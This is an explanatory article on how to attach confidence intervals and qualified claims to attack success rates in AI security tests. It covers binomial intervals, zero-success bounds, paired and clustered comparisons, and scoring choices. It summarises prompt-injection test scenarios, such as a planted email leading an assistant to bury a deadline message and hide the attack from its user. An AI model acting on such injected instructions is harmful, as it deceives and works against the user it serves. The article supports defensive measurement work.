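# Statistical confidence and qualified claims in reports of AI security tests

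## Security test suites and the numbers they report

A security test suite for an AI system is a collection of attacks, with rules for deciding whether each one worked. Testers run the attacks and publish the percentage that succeeded. Developers and buyers use this percentage to compare models and decide what is safe to deploy. How far they can rely on it depends on how many attacks the testers ran, how similar those attacks were, who judged the outcomes and what exactly they attacked.

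AI security tests often cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, hoping the system will obey them as if they came from its user. The usual target is an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as an email account or a command line. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also calls the attack agent hijacking.

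### One test from start to finish

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an email assistant. A user asks the assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One message is a fake marketing email, and the attacker controls part of its text. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a different email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. A scenario consists of a task, an attacker's goal and a place where the attack enters. An attempt is one run of a scenario against the system.

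A security test has to target a specific model and version with specific settings. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models and, in all but three, switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models do before they answer. Such settings can affect the results. When the team later replayed a collection of successful attacks against the model Kimi K2, about 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

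The scorer is the program, AI model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Most scenarios in this study used two scorers. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model graded the agent's final message to the user from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it kept the attack hidden. The attack counted as a success only if the action happened and every grade was above 7. Under that rule, an assistant that buries the deadline email but mentions something odd in its summary counts as having resisted the attack. Another team could reasonably count the attack as a success because the email was still buried.

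The attack success rate, calculated from the labels, is the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its goal. The pass rate is the remaining share. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, a pass rate of 99.5%, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack success rate also depends on what the successes are divided by. Participants in the study could see the reply to an attack before deciding whether to ask for a score. They made 271,588 tries, asked for a score on 67,634 of them, and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divided by all the tries, which gives 3.2% overall; dividing by the scored ones would have given 12.8%. Success can also be counted by scenario. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, in the same contest that produced the 0.5% figure for that model.

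Whether a success rate covers one attempt or several matters most when comparing models. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. An attacker allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The success rate at fifteen attempts was ten times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparing its single-attempt rate of 3.1% with Opus 5's 2.0% would make the models look close.

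### Where the figures come from

A fixed benchmark puts every system through the same list of attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early one for agents, *AgentDojo*, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which produced 629 test cases. A program inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the attacker succeeded. The team avoided using an AI model as the scorer, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on the scorer. They also intended others to add new attacks, because a fixed list goes out of date as defences change.

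In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan for command-line agents, with 40 tasks and 56 attacks. They ran each workable combination of task and attack once per model, and collected 26,220 attempts on 19 models with no added defences. One model's rate is based on 1,977 attempts and another's on 94, but the published average gives both rates the same weight.

Automated scanners are programs that testers run against their own systems. One free scanner, garak, has more than 190 "probes", according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Each probe sends prompts designed to make a system fail in a particular way, and "detectors" check the replies. For each probe, garak prints a count such as 840/840, which means that all 840 replies were acceptable. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, so 840 replies would come from 168 prompts.

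In a human red-team contest, people invent the attacks as they go. The email scenario above comes from a three-week contest in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They could see how the agent responded and adjust their attacks, which is much closer to what a determined attacker does than using a list written in advance. The sample was uneven, however, because participants moved freely between scenarios and between models (whose names the organisers had hidden), and a few skilled people had an outsized effect on the totals. Commercial laboratories also run tests, mostly of security products that companies place around an AI system. NSS Labs, for example, advertises a programme with hundreds of thousands of attack variations.

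The AI system is the target in all of these tests, but in others it is the attacker. Cybench measures how well an agent performs hacking tasks, so a high success rate there is a sign of skill, whereas a high attack success rate is a sign of weakness. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can still be fooled by a fake marketing email. The term "security evaluation" could refer to either kind of test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, uses "red-team testing" to mean adversarial probing for vulnerabilities in AI systems, and leaves it out of its general guidance on evaluations.

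### Why the figure is an estimate

If a tester runs the same suite twice without changing anything, the two totals will probably differ a little. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. Dziemian and colleagues saw this when they replayed successful attacks against the same models they had worked on, and many failed.

The choice of scenarios is another source of chance. A suite of fifty scenarios includes only a few of the many that could have been written, and a different fifty would have given a different rate. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduces the institute's guidance on statistics for AI evaluations, distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A single percentage tends to blur the two. NIST's examples are question-and-answer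 tests, but the distinction also applies to security tests. "How often does this assistant resist these fifty attacks?" is a narrower question than "How often does it resist attacks like these?" Running the same fifty repeatedly can answer the narrower question almost completely. Most people who read a security figure want an answer to the broader one, which requires more scenarios and is less certain for the same amount of data, because the estimate has to allow for which attacks happened to be in the suite.

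A confidence interval is a range, calculated from the data, that allows for this sort of chance variation. garak's manual page *Reporting* shows a typical example, an attack success rate of 45.23% with an interval from 40.50% to 50.30%. The usual confidence level is 95%, which describes the method used to calculate the interval. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?* explains that if someone sampled the same population many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. An interval can also be one-sided. Security testers often care only about how bad things could be, so the useful number for them is the upper bound, the highest attack success rate compatible with the data at the stated confidence level.

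The true rate either lies between 40.50% and 50.30% or does not, and giving a probability that it does requires a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test began. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among the common mistakes the belief that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Under ideal conditions, the result of a second study of the same precision would fall inside the first study's interval about 83% of the time, not 95%, because the second result also varies by chance. A rate outside the interval has not been disproved, since the calculation depends on assumptions, including that the sample was random.

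That last assumption fits security testing poorly, because neither the people who write test suites nor real attackers choose attacks at random. Test writers include the attacks they know about, and attackers look for the ones that work.

Experts also misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group.

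### Precision, scoring and scope

A confidence interval indicates how precise a reported rate is, but neither the interval nor a larger number of attempts shows whether the scoring is right. Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when an AI model scored the record of each run, and 15.4% when programs checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. With so many attempts, chance alone would move either average by less than one percentage point if the attempts were independent of each other. The gap comes from the scorers, which look for somewhat different things. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, likewise found that garak's rates change with the scorer even when the attacks and replies stay the same.

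A system can also have a low rate because it never got far enough to be attacked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the INFUSE benchmark, 3.2% by the AI scorer's count. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short.

The rate applies to the kinds of attack in the suite, the version and configuration of the system, and the sort of attacker the testers had in mind. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own simple set-up and replayed them on the same models inside two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 worked again. Some of the rest would presumably have failed on a second try in the original set-up too, but the drop is large enough that a rate measured on one product shouldn't be assumed to hold for another without testing.

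Two companies could both announce "98% of 50 attacks blocked" after running very different tests. One might have written fifty different scenarios, run each once against the product its customers use, and had a person read every transcript, finding that one attack got through. The other might have sent a single well-known attack fifty times to a model with its tools switched off and used a keyword search to decide which replies were refusals. Its one recorded failure would be a reply that lacked the keywords.

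Even the first company's pass rate is imprecise. A standard calculation gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to just under 100%, so the true attack success rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 11%. For the second company, the same calculation would describe only how that model responds to that one message, and it would be only as reliable as the keyword search.

A reader of the announcement cannot tell which company wrote it, whether the developer had seen the fifty attacks beforehand and trained the system against them, or whether the attackers could change their approach after a failure. The one successful attack counts the same whether it misfiled a newsletter or leaked a password. The system may also have blocked attacks because it could do little at all; an assistant that refuses to open any email would score 100%. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that weaker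 models were often harder to attack, because they failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when the injection had led them to try.

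## Calculating the interval around a pass rate

Suppose a tester runs 100 different attacks on an email assistant, once each, and three succeed. The attack success rate is 3% and the pass rate is 97%. To put a range around these figures, statisticians usually start from the binomial model, which treats the attempts like tosses of a biased coin. Every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. The probability of exactly x successes in n attempts is then

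P(x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways of choosing which x of the n attempts succeed. The tester knows n and x, and wants to know p.

In a real suite, some attacks nearly always work and others never do, so p varies between scenarios. The model still holds if the tester draws scenarios at random from a large pool and runs each once, because every attempt has the same chance of success before the draw (the pool's average). If the tester cares only about these particular 100 scenarios, the total varies less than the model predicts, so the interval is somewhat too wide. Dependence between attempts is a more serious problem because it can make the interval much too narrow. The calculations below assume independent attempts.

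### The textbook interval

The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true one. Writing p̂ for the observed rate x/n, it is

standard error = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For three successes in 100, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 100), or about 1.7 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The interval here is −0.3% to 6.3%.

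The textbook interval can extend below zero, although an attack success rate cannot be negative. In any suite of 14 or more attempts, this happens whenever there are one, two or three successes. Cutting the lower end off at zero does not fix the interval, because the upper end is wrong too. The interval assumes a symmetric bell curve, but the binomial distribution is lopsided when successes are rare. With three successes in 100 attempts, for example, the interval excludes a true rate of 7%, even though a tester would see three or fewer successes about 7% of the time at that rate. With no successes, the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which would mean that the tester had proved the system invulnerable.

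In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the textbook 95% interval, meaning how often it contains the true rate. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 attempts but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval around a single success just reaches 0.5% with 591 attempts but stops just short of it with 592, so those samples no longer count toward coverage. Many textbooks allow the interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues found that coverage under that rule can still be as low as 87.5%, however large the sample.

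### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is a poor guide when successes are few. The interval that E. B. Wilson introduced in 1927 considers each possible true rate p in turn, works out the standard error that p itself would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits:

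[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ], with z = 1.96

For three successful attacks in 100, the Wilson interval is about 1.0% to 8.5%, so the interval for the pass rate is about 91.5% to 99.0%. The Wilson interval extends much further above 3% than below it, as it should.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit U is the rate at which x or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit L is the rate at which x or more would:

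- sum of C(n, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(n − k) for k from 0 to x = 0.025
- sum of C(n, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(n − k) for k from x to n = 0.025

Standard statistical software solves both equations. Three successes in 100 give about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wide, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for any purpose that doesn't demand the guarantee. The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% but is lower for some rates. It is lowest, at roughly 84%, when the true rate is about 0.18 divided by n (0.18% for a suite of 100). These misses happen when an unlikely success places the whole interval above the true rate, so they exaggerate the danger.

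Wilson is therefore a good default for describing a result. For a claim that the attack success rate is below some limit, such as one written into a contract, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is more suitable because its coverage is guaranteed. For a rough check by hand, Brown and colleagues also recommend the Agresti–Coull interval. At the 95% level, this means adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the textbook formula, which gives 0.7% to 8.9% for the example.

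### When no attack succeeds

The exact calculation becomes very simple when x is zero. If the true attack success rate is p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

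| Attempts, none successful | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The values in the last column are higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Either convention is acceptable, but a report has to state which one it uses.

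Medicine has relied on this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reports zero events should say how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can suggest an unobserved side effect is more frequent than it really is. Fifty failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of 5.8%, and also with one of 0.001%.

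Security papers often report a rate of zero without an interval. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) ran 94 prompt injections against each of ten models and reports a vulnerability rate of 0% for six of them. The upper bound for each of the six is 3.1%. *The Framing Gap* (2026) used 20 trials for each class of attack, so a zero for a single class is consistent with a true rate of nearly 14%. Across all ten classes, no attack succeeded in 200 trials against GPT-4o, with a Wilson interval of 0.0% to 1.9%. This narrower interval applies to the average over the ten classes and does not rule out a higher rate for any one of them.

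### How many attempts a claim needs

Turning the formula around gives the number of attempts that would support a claim if none of them succeeds:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Claiming that the rate is below 1% requires 299 attempts, and claiming that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. Each further tenfold reduction in the claimed limit requires about ten times as many attempts.

A system that meets the 1% target can still fail the test. If its true rate is 0.5%, all 299 attempts will fail only about 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, the chance is about 74%. A tester who expects an occasional success can allow for one, but the 1% claim then requires 473 attempts instead of 299. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Extending a 299-attempt run to 473 after seeing one success gives a bad system two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

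The same formula, reversed, gives a lower bound on the rate when every trial succeeds. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) applies it to defences that certify a result by a vote among several copies. At least six unanimous votes are needed to show, at the two-sided 95% level, that the underlying rate is above one half, so a unanimous vote of five is not enough.

### Comparing two systems

Two systems' intervals can overlap even when the data show a clear difference, so readers who compare systems by checking for overlap can miss it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to statistics for language model tests, gives the standard error of a difference between two separate samples as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates. The overlap check in effect uses SE_A + SE_B, which is always larger. When the two standard errors are equal, a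 gap of 2.8 times that standard error is significant at the 5% level, but the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times.

Two success rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), one older attack method succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Wilson interval of 13.3% to 28.9%, and another succeeded in 9 of 100, with an interval of 4.8% to 16.2%. These intervals overlap, but if the two sets of attempts are separate samples, the difference of 11 percentage points has an interval of about 1 to 21 points, which excludes zero. Inferring a real difference from a wide gap between intervals is safer than inferring no difference from an overlap. The paper's own method reached 64%, with an interval starting at 54.2%, which is far enough above the other two intervals to indicate a real difference.

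Two systems can be compared more precisely when both face the same scenarios. Some scenarios are harder than others for every system, and taking the difference in scores on each scenario removes that shared variation. Miller recommends doing this wherever possible and calls the gain in precision "free". The ordinary standard error formula is applied to these differences as a single sample.

For outcomes that are simply success or failure, the exact McNemar test does the same job without a bell curve. It ignores every scenario on which the two systems had the same outcome. Let b be the number of scenarios where the attack succeeded only against system A, and c the number where it succeeded only against system B. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of these b + c scenarios would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split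 at least as uneven as the observed one. When b and c differ, it is

p-value = 2 × [ sum of C(b + c, k) for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c ] ÷ 2^(b + c)

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, or protective filters, used this test to compare two versions of the same 100 attack prompts. In one comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 52 prompts succeeded in the first version and 28 in the second. The formula gives the published p-value, 0.000003, if 26 prompts succeeded only in the first version and 2 only in the second. Treating the two versions as separate samples would have given a p-value of about 0.0004, and an interval for the difference of 11 to 37 points instead of 15 to 33.

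The test may also fail to distinguish two strong systems. If attacks succeed on five scenarios against one system and on none against the other, the p-value is 0.063, above the usual 5% threshold. Pass rates of 95% and 100% on the same 100 scenarios therefore do not distinguish two products at that threshold. With six successful attacks against none, the p-value falls to 0.031.

Pairing requires that the two systems faced the same tests. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents and counted only the questions that a model answered properly without the attack. Each model therefore had its own set of eligible questions, and Pan and colleagues caution against reading the success rates as a direct safety ranking.

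Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference in scores on a single test. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of size δ at 80%. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points requires 969 questions. In security tests, the differences of interest are often smaller. Distinguishing an attack success rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 2,300 attempts on each system if the samples are separate, and fewer if pairing reduces the variance.

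### Many comparisons at once

With a 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally secure systems produces a false alarm. Across twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models. Comparing every pair would take 78 comparisons, and about four could look significant even if all the models were equally vulnerable.

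The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's version is less strict and gives the same protection. With m comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values, checks the smallest against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) applied Holm's version to McNemar tests of one attack against several others, and its main comparison remained significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0015.

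Suppose a suite has ten categories of 50 attacks each and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate for any one category is 5.8%. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold together, a tester using the Bonferroni correction would have to raise each to 10.1%. A report that selects its best category after seeing the results and quotes the uncorrected bound overstates what the test found.

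### The argument over approximate methods

Miller's guide recommends the textbook interval. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The main alternative then in use was the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, allowing repeats, and measures how much the rate varies among them. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary cases.

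Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current tests are too small for the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from models whose true success rates they knew. The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian one came close to 95% at every test size.

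The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favours the Bayesian method in one respect, because it draws the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, as their Bayesian calculation assumes. To check whether this mattered, they also simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones. For security tests, the evenly drawn rates if anything make the textbook interval look better than it is, because many of them are near 50%, where that interval works best.

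The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. In security testing, the number of successful attacks is a better guide to whether the method is safe than the number of attempts. With 150 successes in 5,000 attempts, the textbook and Wilson limits differ by less than 0.05 percentage points. With one success in 5,000, the textbook upper limit is 0.06% and Wilson's is 0.11%, almost twice as high. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work to calculate, there is little reason to prefer the textbook one for a pass rate near 100%.

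### Bayesian intervals and their priors

Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% Bayesian interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided the analyst's starting assumption about plausible rates, known as the prior, is right. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After x successes in n attempts, the updated description is a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions:

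Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

The interval is the middle 95% of this curve. For three successes in 100, it runs from about 1.1% to 8.4%, very close to the Wilson interval. With no successes in 100, the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, nearly the same as the exact method's.

The choice of prior matters more when successes are few. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It lowers the upper bound for zero successes in 100 from 2.9% to about 1.9%. A prior based on the developer's own confidence can have a much larger effect. If the developer starts from a prior with an average attack success rate of 0.1%, such as Beta(1, 999), the upper bound is 0.30% before any testing. After 100 failed attacks it is 0.27%, so almost all of the reassurance comes from the prior.

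Bowyer and colleagues avoid such priors for this reason, although they note that accurate prior information would give tighter intervals. Their approach is better for comparing two models on a small set of shared questions, where the textbook and bootstrap intervals for the difference did badly in their simulations. It also gives the probability that one model is better than the other. Reports that give a Bayesian interval should name the prior and, when successes are few, show the result under at least one other prior.

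### How recent security papers report their intervals

Several papers from 2026 use Wilson intervals throughout. *0%, 45%, or 99%* and *The Great Pretender* (2026) both give the reason that many of their rates are close to 0 or 100%. The interval still depends on the sample size entered. *The Great Pretender* ran 1,000 prompts five times each and entered 5,000, as if the repeats were independent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on one defence. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.02%, but it does not apply because the attacker adjusted its attacks in response to earlier results, so the attempts were not independent.

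*The Framing Gap* identifies three sources of variation in an attack success rate, including the wording of the attack, and is unusual in acknowledging that its Wilson intervals capture only one of them. It therefore treats its pooled rates as descriptive and does not rank conditions that differ by less than the variation between runs.

Some papers still use the bootstrap on small samples. *AttackEval* (2026) applied it to categories of 25 prompts. If all 25 attacks in a category fail, every new sample drawn from them also contains 25 failures, so the interval has zero width, as the textbook one does. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect prompt injection, also used the bootstrap, but sensibly withheld its figure for how serious the misses were when a detector had missed fewer than ten attacks.

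Publishing the counts would let readers repeat the calculation. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a Wilson interval for every attack success rate, including 0.00% to 2.60% for no successes in 144. In the same table, a rate of 1.16% has an interval of 0.38% to 4.92%, which is the interval for two successes in 144. But two successes in 144 is a rate of 1.39%, and no whole number of successes out of 144 gives 1.16%. The rate may be an average over several groups of tests, but the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

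Percentages without counts can hide how small a change was. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a model was trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate on a set of web-browsing tasks fell from 2.4% to 0%. The rates listed for these tasks would all fit a suite of 84 attacks. If that was the size, the number of successful attacks fell from two to none. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5 for that change, and the upper bound on the new rate is 3.5%, higher than the rate before training. The evidence is much stronger for a looser measure of success on the same tasks, which counts attacks that got only part of the way. That rate fell from 20.2% to 1.2%, or from 17 successes to one if there were 84 attacks.

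## Repeated attempts and related test cases

The intervals calculated so far assume that the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the outcome of another. A suite of 50 scenarios run 20 times each breaks that assumption. It produces 1,000 results, but if an attack works on the first three runs of a scenario, it will probably work on the fourth. The later runs of that scenario add little information, less than a single run of a 51st scenario would.

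### Two sources of variation

Runs of one scenario differ because the model chooses its words partly by chance. Scenarios differ because some attacks are better written than others and some tasks leave the system more exposed. Miller separates the two. For n scenarios drawn at random and run m times each,

variance of the measured rate = ( V_between + V_within / m ) / n

V_between measures how much the true success rate varies across scenarios. V_within is the average variance of a single run around its own scenario's rate. Adding runs per scenario reduces only the V_within term, while adding scenarios reduces both terms.

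In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes V_between 1/12 and V_within 1/6. Running every question twice cuts the variance by a third. Six runs cut it by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. In an example with true-or-false questions, zero temperature turns every rate above one half into 100% and every lower rate into 0%, which triples V_between. In a security test, it could also hide attacks, because an attack that works on 30% of runs at the product's normal temperature may never work at zero.

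### The design effect

When each outcome is simply success or failure, a single number can describe the balance between the two sources. This is r, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, and it equals V_between divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, r is 0. If each attack either always works or never does, r is 1. Putting r into the variance formula gives

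variance = [ p(1 − p) / (nm) ] × [ 1 + (m − 1)r ]

The first bracket is the variance that nm independent tests would have. The second is the design effect, the factor by which repetition increases that variance. The effective number of tests is the number of attempts divided by the design effect.

For 50 scenarios run 20 times each with r = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, so the 1,000 attempts count as about 116 independent tests. If 30 of the attempts succeed, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 7.9%, compared with 2.1% to 4.3% if all 1,000 attempts were independent.

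| Scenarios | Runs of each | Attempts | Effective number of tests if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 116 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 123 |
| 250 | 20 | 5,000 | 581 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

However often the tester repeats the 50 scenarios, the effective number cannot exceed 50/0.4, or 125.

This discount applies to claims about attacks like the ones in the suite. For a claim about these 50 scenarios only, differences between scenarios add no error, because the test includes all 50. V_between drops out of the formula, and at r = 0.4 the 1,000 attempts give about the same precision as 1,670 independent draws from a large pool.

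### Clustered standard errors

Scenarios can be related too. A suite may contain the same injection in ten languages, one fake invoice with different company names, or hundreds of variants that a program generated from a single attack. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and so are the repeated runs of one scenario. The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allows for both:

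SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

N is the total number of results, s_i is an individual result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every pair of distinct results in the same cluster, counted in both orders. The products are mostly positive when results in a cluster tend to agree, which increases the standard error, but they roughly cancel when the results are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error.

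Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on ordinary question-and-answer tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions provide as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one 0.86, so the 2,500 questions provide as much information as about 700 independent ones. Translating the same attacks into several languages could similarly leave an attack suite with a much smaller effective sample size than its number of test cases.

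If every scenario has the same number of runs, the tester can simply calculate a success rate for each scenario and treat the 50 rates as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √50 is almost exactly the clustered standard error.

The bootstrap needs a similar change. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that resamples whole clusters. For the 50 scenarios, the method draws 50 at random with repeats allowed, keeps all 20 runs of each, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the interval. The library also offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, but Chandrahas warns that these assume independent results.

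Both methods need a fair number of clusters. With only a dozen, the clustered error is a rough estimate and tends to be too small. The tester also has to decide what counts as a cluster, which isn't always obvious. In AgentDojo, each test case shares its user task with some cases and its attacker goal with others. Clustering by task gives 97 groups, while clustering by goal gives 27. A cautious tester can calculate the error both ways and report the larger.

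### Why r is unknown when nothing succeeds

Estimating r requires some variation in the results. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the results don't vary between or within scenarios, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The bootstrap again gives an interval of zero width.

The choice of r then makes a large difference to the upper bound. For no successes in 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound is 0.3% with r = 0, about 2.5% with r = 0.4, and 5.8% with r = 1, the same as for 50 single attempts. A tester could take a value of r from an earlier test in which some attacks succeeded, perhaps on a weaker model, but would have to assume that vulnerability is spread across scenarios in the same way in both tests.

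The 5.8% bound needs no such assumption. It requires only that the tester drew the 50 scenarios independently from the wider set that the claim covers. For any given average success rate, the chance of seeing no successes is greatest when the vulnerability is concentrated in a few scenarios where the attack always succeeds, and the bound allows for that case. A report with no successes can therefore give the bound based on the number of scenarios as its main figure, and include any tighter bound with the value of r used to calculate it.

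### NIST's statistical model

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar possible questions. The best estimates of the two are often nearly equal, but their uncertainty differs, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

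As an alternative to simple averages, Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other sciences have long used. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. Applied to attacks, a simple version would be

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = v_j + u_i

where p_ij is the chance that the attack in scenario i works on system j. The term v_j is the system's general vulnerability, and u_i describes how effective the scenario is against systems in general. The analyst treats the u_i as random draws from a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. Averaging p_ij over the whole curve, instead of over the scenarios in the suite, gives the expected success rate on new scenarios of the same kind.

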